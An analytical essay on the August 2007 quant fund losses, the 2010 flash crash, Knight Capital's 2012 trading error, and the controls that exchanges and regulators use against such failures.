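*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) used a record of about 805 million trades to study which shares the funds were selling and when they started, which daily returns can't show. The trades were in the S&P 1500, an index of 1,500 US companies, and took place from July to September 2007.

They began by building five portfolios of the kind that quantitative funds were likely to hold. Each ranked the stocks by one measure, or factor:

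- book value relative to share price
- earnings relative to share price
- cash flow relative to share price
- price momentum, the stock's return over roughly the past year, leaving out the latest month
- earnings momentum, the growth in quarterly earnings relative to its usual variability

Every month they sorted the stocks into ten equal groups on each measure, then bought the top group and sold the bottom group short. If funds were closing such portfolios, trading should have been unusually heavy in the top and bottom groups. To test this, they fitted the following equation each day:

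TO(i) = γ + Σ δ(f) × |D(i,f) − 5.5| + η(i)

TO(i) is the fraction of company i's shares that changed hands that day. D(i,f) is the group, from 1 to 10, that the stock falls into on factor f, so |D − 5.5| is largest for groups 1 and 10. The sum runs over the five factors, and η(i) is the part they don't explain. Before July 2007, the factors never explained more than 5% of the differences in trading between stocks. In early August they explained over 10%. A similar equation for returns explained 13.9% of the differences in returns on 8 August, the highest share that year.

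Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker. Every five minutes it bought the 10% of stocks that had just fallen most, sold short the 10% that had just risen most, and closed both positions five minutes later. On 1 August it earned an average of 0.05% per trade. On 8 August it lost an average of 0.19%, about twelve times the standard deviation of its daily averages in July. Holding positions for an hour instead of five minutes more than tripled that day's loss.

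They then ran this market maker separately on different groups of stocks, and found signs of two waves of selling:

- On Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30, portfolios that favoured high book value and high earnings relative to price fell, while the other three gained slightly.
- On Monday 6 August, from the opening of the market until about 13:00, a larger wave affected stocks at the extremes of all five factors. It was strongest among financial companies.

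In 2007, Khandani and Lo dated the start of the selling to Tuesday. Monday looked normal in that study because the second wave of selling was over by early afternoon and the contrarian strategy still made money over the whole day.

Khandani and Lo suspect that a withdrawal of market makers also contributed to the much larger losses on Wednesday and Thursday. By 2007, hedge funds did much of the market making in US shares, and they had no duty to continue when they were losing money. If they withdrew after losses on Monday and Tuesday, the remaining sales would have moved prices much further. Those who stayed did very well, as contrarian positions based on the 8 August price moves returned 8.2% over five days without leverage.

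This explanation fits the timing, but the evidence is indirect because the data do not identify who traded. Other investors might have produced the same price patterns. The strongest evidence for a forced sale is the reversal on Friday. If the shares had fallen because of bad news about the companies, most of the loss should have lasted.

The original seller's motive is even less certain. The seller may have been a firm that had mortgage losses and needed cash. But Khandani and Lo consider it equally possible that the first sales were voluntary, and that several managers prudently decided to reduce their leverage without knowing how many others held the same shares.

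### How one fund's sale spreads to another

Suppose funds A and B each own $400 million of one group of stocks and have sold short $400 million of another group. Each has $100 million of capital, so its leverage is 8:1, the most its lenders allow. Fund A's parent company loses money on mortgages and orders the fund to halve its positions. Fund A sells $200 million of the stocks it owns and buys back $200 million of those it has sold short.

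Suppose every $100 million of trading moves prices by 0.5%. The stocks that both funds own fall by 1%, and the stocks they have sold short rise by 1%. Fund B loses $4 million on each side, or 8% of its capital, without trading.

Its positions still total $800 million ($396 million long and $404 million short), but its capital is now $92 million. The limit of eight times capital allows $736 million, so the fund must close $64 million of positions, about $32 million on each side. These trades move prices by another 0.16%, and the process soon dies out.

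The outcome depends on how many funds are in fund B's position. Ten such funds would have to trade $320 million on each side, which would move prices by 1.6%, more than fund A's original sale did. The table shows two rounds of this process, excluding any losses the funds make on the sales themselves.

| Funds like B | Price move from A's sale | Price move from first forced sales | Price move from second forced sales | Loss of capital at each fund |
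|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.16% | 0.02% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 35% |

Initially, the size of each round of forced sales is the size of the previous round multiplied by 0.16 times the number of funds. The sales shrink from round to round if there are six or fewer funds and grow if there are seven or more. A fund that knew its own leverage and the usual price impact of its trades could still misjudge its risk by a factor of four, because it did not know whether it was the only fund or one of ten.

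This feedback resembles the one from VaR limits, but it can occur without a rise in volatility. It also has little effect on a market index, because the funds sell one group of stocks and buy another. The S&P 500 could therefore rise on Tuesday and Wednesday while market-neutral funds lost heavily.

Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. The strategy is meaningless, but if one fund had to sell quickly, all the others would lose, regardless of how good their models were.

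### The "25-standard deviation" remark

David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a fall that large on a given day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, and the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. Even one such day is overwhelming evidence that the model had the wrong standard deviation or the wrong shape of distribution.

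The simulated strategy shows a milder version of the same error. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%. By that measure, the loss on Thursday 9 August was 5.5 standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce about once in 200,000 years of trading, and Friday's gain was 11.4 standard deviations.

Khandani and Lo found it disingenuous to call a strategy successful except in 25-standard-deviation events. The risk of a large loss was part of the strategy, and managers should have weighed it against the expected profit.

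Fitting a model to more data would not have solved the problem, because even the whole period from 1995 to 2006 contained no example of a mass sale of these portfolios. The contrarian strategy was hardly affected in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Fewer funds combined bonds and shares then than in 2007, and long/short equity funds were probably smaller and less leveraged.

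The funds may also have created endogenous risk in another way, by helping to make their own risk look small. By buying shares that had fallen and selling shares that had risen, they dampened price movements. The lower volatility made higher leverage seem safe, and that leverage made a forced sale more dangerous.

### Why no fund could see the crowding

When many funds hold the same positions, each fund's risk depends on how many others hold them, how much those funds have borrowed and what would make them sell, none of which it can see. Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

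Jeremy Stein, an economist at Harvard, argued in his 2009 presidential address to the American Finance Association that crowding is worst in strategies that don't rely on an independent estimate of what an asset is worth. A fund that buys a share for $40 because it believes it is worth $50 can see its opportunity shrink as others buy and the price rises. A momentum fund buys because the price has risen, so purchases by other momentum funds look like a reason to buy more. Lasse Pedersen, in his 2009 paper *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, compared the danger to a crowded theatre, where each person's risk depends on how many others will run for the same door.

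The contrarian strategy's return had declined for a decade, which gave some warning, but an ambiguous one. The decline could mean that too many funds were using the strategy, or simply that trading had become cheaper and more efficient. Funds usually responded by borrowing more, which made the crowding worse.

Even with better information, funds would still have had an incentive to borrow. Khandani and Lo argued that if all funds agreed to reduce their leverage, each could profit by breaking the agreement while the others kept the market safe. Investors also tend to leave funds that earn less than their competitors, so a cautious manager might lose clients before the caution proved useful.

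### Later episodes, from 2025 to 2026

Quantitative equity funds lost money again in summer 2025, but much more slowly. From June to late July they lost 4.2%, by Goldman Sachs's estimate, while US shares rose by about 8%. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) found that heavily shorted stocks had risen while momentum stocks and profitable companies had lagged. Stocks that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A model that treats each factor separately would therefore have underestimated the losses.

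MSCI also saw signs that funds had closed some crowded positions, but this time there was no collapse. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025), funds recovered about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month. Qube Research & Technologies' flagship fund lost 4.5% in July but was still up more than 13% for the year.

That October, momentum trades in technology shares, gold and cryptocurrencies reversed. Quantitative funds were down 1.7% partway through the month, and a $20 billion Renaissance fund had reportedly lost about 15% by 10 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*. Funds run by human stock pickers were roughly flat, so the losses again fell mostly on funds that used models.

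In October 2026, human stock pickers lost 3.5% and quantitative funds lost 3.6%, according to Goldman data reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month since Goldman's records began in 2016 in which both groups lost more than 3%. An index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, almost three times as much as the S&P 500, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*.

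Goldman's daily figures show the same change. From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, stock pickers, quantitative funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they did so three times, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026).

The 2026 losses are less clear evidence of forced selling than those of August 2007. Investors had become more doubtful about AI companies, which could explain a lasting fall in their shares regardless of who held them. But the losses show that funds can crowd into the same positions without using similar models. Using models also does not make such losses inevitable. Renaissance gained 6% in October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

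### Is crowding measured better now?

Funds can now buy much better estimates of crowding than most had in 2007. One part of MSCI's crowding score measures how closely the stocks at either extreme of a factor move together, after removing the effects of the market and some other common influences. If many funds trade these stocks as a group, the stocks' prices should move together more than the companies' businesses would explain. Banks that lend to hedge funds also publish summaries of their clients' trades and leverage, which are the source of most of the recent figures above.

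These measures are still incomplete. MSCI, which sells its score to investors, acknowledged that it could not directly measure the effect it had found without the funds' holdings. Each bank sees only its own clients. MSCI's correlation measure covers the past 63 trading days, so three days like those of August 2007 would make up less than 5% of its data. MSCI's account of the summer 2025 losses came three months later, so it does not show that the score would have warned anyone in time.

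Even a fund that knows a trade is crowded may stay in it. A crowded trade is often profitable while money is still flowing into it, so a manager who leaves early gives up returns that competitors still earn. On 1 July 2026, Goldman told clients that stock pickers had gained 4% in June, partly by joining trades already rising, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds reap June gains by piling into short bets* (2026). A week later the bank reported that those funds had lost 2.2% since 22 June in crowded technology trades. Over the same period, quantitative funds lost a quarter of their gains for the year, as Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*.

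## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. No news could explain either move. In August 2007, by contrast, forced sales had taken days to spread from one fund to another.

Two US regulators investigated the crash together because it affected both of their markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Their staffs published the official account on 30 September 2010. Its description of the futures market drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2017, so the two accounts are not fully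 independent.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. The staffs measured this in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index and one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Standing orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 14:30 New York time.

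At 14:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The SEC–CFTC report did not name the company, but others soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm instructed only to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

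For the first few minutes the market absorbed the sales. Some buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and hold almost nothing overnight. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought futures while selling the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that holds all the shares in the index. This passed the selling on to the stock market.

Between 14:41 and 14:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and prices began to drop steeply. With few other buyers left, these firms then traded mostly with one another, which the staffs compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

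By 14:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, so at its average pace it could have used up all of those orders in 24 seconds.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a given level. The exchange's system stops matching buyers with sellers if one stop order would set off another and move the price more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with its usual opening auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. By 15:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

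Many individual shares reached their most extreme prices after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 14:46, one cent at 14:49 and $39.51 at 14:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Nobody had meant to trade at such extreme prices. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times could meet that duty with an absurd one, called a stub quote, and incoming orders reached these quotes once all the serious orders were gone.

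Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. Many came from ordinary investors' stop orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed but let less extreme ones stand, so an investor whose shares had sold at 59% below the 14:40 price got nothing back.

### How a volume target speeds up selling

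Selling a fixed share of trading volume is usually cautious, because a busy market tends to have many buyers and a seller can trade more without moving the price. But on 6 May much of the volume came from intermediaries reselling the same contracts to one another, and volume rose while the number of willing buyers fell.

To see how this feeds back, suppose 10,000 contracts trade each minute for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Suppose also that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the algorithm's own sale. If V(t) is the total volume in minute t, then

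V(t+1) = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × V(t)

In a calm market, a contract might pass through a market maker or two before it reaches an investor who keeps it, so m is about 3. In a panic, nobody wants to keep it, and m might be 15. The table starts from a minute in which 10,000 contracts trade.

| Minute | Algorithm's sales, m = 3 | Algorithm's sales, m = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,143 | 2,115 |
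| 3 | 1,209 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,226 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,231 | 8,959 |

With m = 3, sales level off at about 1,230 a minute, but with m = 15 they keep growing until the order runs out. The threshold is m = 1/0.09, or about 11. An instruction that is harmless on most days can therefore cause runaway selling on a few, and a test on ordinary days would not reveal that risk.

The real figures fit this pattern. In the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded each minute, according to Kirilenko and colleagues' data. At 9% of that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to complete the order. It sold an average of about 2,600 a minute between 14:32 and the pause. Some of the extra volume would have occurred anyway, since trading was heavy all day.

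The company had made one other sale at least this large in the twelve months before the crash, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May. Even a simple rule, such as selling 250 contracts a minute for five hours, would have broken the feedback loop, because the pace of selling would no longer have depended on how much others were trading. A price limit would also have broken it, but could have left the company without its hedge on the kind of day it wanted one.

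### Why the market makers withdrew together

Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far too fast. In interviews with the regulators' staffs, the firms gave sensible reasons for this. A sudden drop of 5% might mean that the data feed was faulty, or it might have pushed the firm past its own limits on losses or positions. Firms also worried that their systems might not cope with the number of orders.

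Trading firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades and not others. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $15, after a fall from $40, and sells them a few minutes later at $39. It appears to have made $24,000. But if the exchange cancels the purchase because the price was more than 60% below $40, the sale still stands. The firm now owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have, and if the price is back at $40, it loses $1,000 buying them. A firm that bought at the bottom could therefore lose money even if the price recovered as it expected, and nobody knew during the crash how far a price had to move before the exchanges would cancel a trade.

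Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it. But if every market maker in a share pauses after a 5% fall, such a fall leaves the share with no market makers, even if each firm rarely pauses. Varying the limits helps less than one might expect, because when a firm with a 3% limit withdraws, the next sale moves the price further, which can trigger another firm's 4% limit, and so on.

Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market. A few went back to trading by hand and could follow only a handful of shares. Any firm that stayed would have had to absorb everyone else's selling by itself.

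When one firm pauses, it withdraws its bids while others keep selling, but the CME's pause stopped the sellers too. This gave buyers time to notice that the price was low and enter orders. The pause lasted five seconds, which is long for a trading program but hardly enough time for a person to react. It covered only futures, so it did not directly help Accenture's shares. After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

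### What the high-frequency traders did

Politicians and much of the public blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues could check this unusually well because the CFTC gave them a confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the buying and selling accounts. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash.

They sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, ended those days with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed very close to that position during the day. The 16 most active intermediaries became the "High Frequency Traders" and the rest became the "Market Makers". Accounts that traded heavily in one direction became "Fundamental" buyers or sellers. Most of the remaining volume came from "Opportunistic Traders", who probably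 include the arbitrageurs.

| Category | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

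The intermediaries took positions too small to absorb the big order. Over the four days, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. While prices were falling on 6 May, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, and Opportunistic Traders took most of the difference. Anyone who looked at the trading volume on an ordinary day could easily have thought the market had far more capacity, because the 16 High Frequency Trader accounts did a third of the trading.

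To find out whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour in the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues fitted an equation to each second of trading:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i)Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y is the group's holdings, Δy the change in them, and Δp the change in price, in ticks of a quarter of an index point. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20. They then tested whether the coefficients differed while prices were collapsing.

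Market Makers normally bought about 15 contracts in the same second for every tick the price fell, which cushioned the fall. During the crash, they bought only about one per tick. But they responded to price falls from a few seconds earlier with more buying than usual, so they seem to have delayed their buying more than they stopped it.

Even in normal trading, the High Frequency Traders did not cushion price falls within the same second. They sold about 31 contracts for every tick the price fell, and this response did not change significantly during the crash. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about half, but not a smaller one. The equation also explains only about 2% of the second-to-second variation in their holdings, so it describes little of their trading.

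The study also shows that on 6 May these firms accounted for 26% of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting bid. Their share was 39% for the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. They often took the last bids at a given price just before the price dropped.

The evidence indicates that high-frequency traders did not start the crash. They held far too few contracts to do so, and they traded much as they had all week. They may still have made it worse. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues said that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile. The published paper is more cautious and makes no causal claim from the equation. I would put more weight on the 2,000 contracts these traders sold between 14:41 and 14:44, just as buyers were running out. A strategy that is harmless when there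 are plenty of buyers can do damage without them, even if its code stays the same.

### The dispute over causes

The SEC–CFTC report gave the large sell order a central role in its explanation of the crash, in a market that was already fragile. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) agreed that "there was no one culprit". Aldrich and colleagues later examined every change in the visible order book, to the millisecond, and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which a similar order produces a similar crash once most of the slower investors have left. The simulation shows that the explanation could be right, but other models might produce the same prices.

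The sell order explains when the crash happened and why it started in futures, but it explains the size of the fall less well. The algorithm was designed to make up only about 9% of trading. The data company Nanex argued that it never sold at the buyers' price and only posted offers for others to accept, which pushes prices down less. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who obtained Waddell & Reed's own trading data, found that about half its orders did sell at the buyers' price. After the pause, the algorithm sold its last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, almost three times as fast as before, while prices were rising. Buyers had come back by then, so their earlier absence must be a large part of any explanation of the fall.

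In April 2015, the US authorities offered another cause for the crash. The CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders (CFTC, 2015). His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them with the price so that nobody could accept them. On 6 May these orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao pleaded guilty to criminal charges, agreed to pay more than $38 million in the civil case, and admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

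That imbalance was real, with more than twice as many sell orders as buy orders by early afternoon, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. Spoofing may help explain why buyers were nervous before 14:32, but Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall. He also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least eleven other days, none of which ended in a similar crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that imbalances so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not even a necessary condition for the crash, though they could not exclude that some firm's program was monitoring that part of the book and withdrew because of it. Sarao's admission in a settlement establishes what he did but is poor evidence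 of how the market would have behaved without him.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argued that the flow of orders had become "toxic", meaning that market makers were increasingly losing money to better-informed traders. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume and averages the gap between buying and selling as a share of each bucket's volume. If the traders dealing with market makers initiate purchases of 30,000 contracts and sales of 10,000 in a bucket of 40,000, that bucket scores 0.5. They reported that VPIN had risen for hours and days before the crash, and proposed a contract based on it that market makers could use to manage the risk instead of leaving the market.

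If Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara were right, the market makers' withdrawal was a reasonable response to something measurable, and a regulator could have seen it coming. But Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN predicted short-run volatility poorly and reached its record only after the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that their critics had tested a method they did not advocate. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, a further reply circulated before the journal's 2014 issue, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) made a point that seems to me decisive. VPIN is correlated with volume and volatility by construction, and they found that it adds nothing to a forecast that already accounts for current volume and volatility, which anyone can observe. Market makers may still have left because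 they feared better-informed traders, but VPIN is weak evidence that they did and a doubtful warning signal.

The last candidate is delayed data. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, at about the time the crash began, some reports of SPY trades started reaching the public record later and later. Once the delay passed 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking the trades as late, and prices began to recover right after the labels appeared. Traders who saw old prices mixed with new ones would have had good reason to stop trading, and to return once they could tell the two apart. The delay would explain why traders withdrew, and the labels are an alternative to the five-second pause as an explanation of the recovery. The pause and the labels came so close together that timing alone can't separate their effects. The delay might also have been only a symptom of heavy trading, and Aldrich and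 colleagues called their findings on it preliminary.

A large order, a lopsided order book and bad data could all have acted in the same few minutes, so these explanations conflict less than the debate over them suggests. No one can rerun the afternoon without one of these factors to test its effect.

### What investigators could see afterwards

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the regulators' staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. They took 147 days to account for a fall that lasted less than five minutes, partly because of the volume of data. For the preliminary report alone, the SEC had gathered records of over 19 billion traded shares and quotes for more than 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

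Sarao could have been found sooner despite the volume of data. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the CME's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because they were not considering it. The broker Themis Trading pointed out that every order carried a code identifying the trader. Sorting the orders by that code would have shown one person changing orders for more than 20 million contracts in a day, compared with fewer than 19 million for everyone else combined.

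Each of the two research datasets lacked information that the other had. Kirilenko and colleagues knew which account made each trade, but their data left out orders that never led to a trade. Sarao's layered orders led to trades in only 81 contracts that day, so his program was almost invisible there. Aldrich and colleagues could see the orders but not who had placed them. One dataset also recorded time only to the second, while the other recorded it to the millisecond. This difference matters because identifying a cause can depend on the sequence of events within a second.

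Share orders were even harder to trace, because shares traded on many exchanges that did not use a common code for each customer. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single record that tracks each order from origin to execution or cancellation. Even a complete record of orders omits the instructions that produced them. Aldrich and colleagues had no access to the trading programs running on 6 May, and the regulators' staffs had to ask the firms why their systems had paused.

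## Knight Capital, trading halts and kill switches

Researchers still disagree about what caused the flash crash, but the failure of Knight Capital two years later has a much simpler explanation. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it ran software that it had installed incorrectly, and lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes.

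The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How unused code sent millions of orders

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which ran on eight servers and split each customer's order into smaller ones. If a customer wanted 500 shares, SMARS might send five orders for 100 shares each. It had to stop sending orders once the customer had all 500.

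The error built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.
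4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages, but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

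Knight could have caught the error before the market opened. From 08:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

After the opening at 09:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code was still on those servers, so the flag now switched on Power Peg there too.

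By the time the orders stopped, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### The market access rule and the checks Knight lacked

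A rule to prevent such accidents was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (November 2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether the orders are its own or its customers'. Its central requirement is automatic checks that block bad orders before they reach the market. The table compares the rule's main requirements with what the SEC found at Knight.

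| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit | Limits on some accounts and trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Block orders with an implausible price or size, and duplicates | Checks on orders entering SMARS, but inadequate checks on those leaving it |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
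| Review the controls every year, with certification by the chief executive | Reviews that never considered a fault in SMARS, and a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's most expensive control failure was probably that its account limits were not linked to its orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. Knight's positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the limit could have stopped the orders within about a second. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades. The screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

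The SEC wrote, correctly, that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event, but this would catch only installation errors. A control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught any fault that made the program trade too much, including faults nobody had thought of.

Knight's reviews could not have exposed these gaps, because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. Knight fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask what would stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

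Knight also had no procedure for using a kill switch, a control that immediately stops the automated actions of one firm or system. Its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and disconnecting one means abandoning customers' orders during the trading day. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when they passed a limit on profit or loss, but SMARS had no similar control.

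A kill switch only prevents further trades. After the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of shares that it could not afford to keep. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Why most of the loss stayed within one firm

Knight's error affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have had and others better ones. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

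But the failure did not spread as those of 2007 and 2010 had. The faulty code was only on Knight's servers, so no other firm made the same mistake. Knight's losses also did not come from a popular strategy, so they did not force other firms using the same strategy to sell. In the earlier formula, the correlation between Knight's error and other firms' errors was about zero, and the loss fell mainly on Knight's own capital.

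Knight's failure would have hurt other firms mainly because many brokers relied on it to carry out their customers' orders. If Knight had gone bankrupt, they would have had to send those orders elsewhere at short notice. The market access rule works well against an error like Knight's because the firm that can prevent the error also bears most of its cost, but it does much less against a crash in which every firm's orders look reasonable and stay within that firm's limits.

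### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges therefore also have controls that apply to everyone. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading of any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Starting in 2013, they replaced it with a system called limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band of prices.

The band is centred on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. It extends 5% either way for most large companies and actively traded funds, and 10% for most smaller companies. If the average is $40 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The band would have prevented Accenture from trading at one cent a few minutes after it traded at $39.98.

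The bands stop sudden jumps but not steady declines. If a stock falls by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5–3% above the current price, so the price stays within a 5% band. At that rate, the stock could lose more than a third of its value in 45 minutes without triggering a pause.

Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, stop trading in all US shares when an index falls far enough below the previous day's close. The exchanges adopted the first version after the crash of October 1987 and have changed the thresholds several times. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms.

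| Approved | Index | Thresholds | Length of halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow Jones | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow Jones | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow Jones | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

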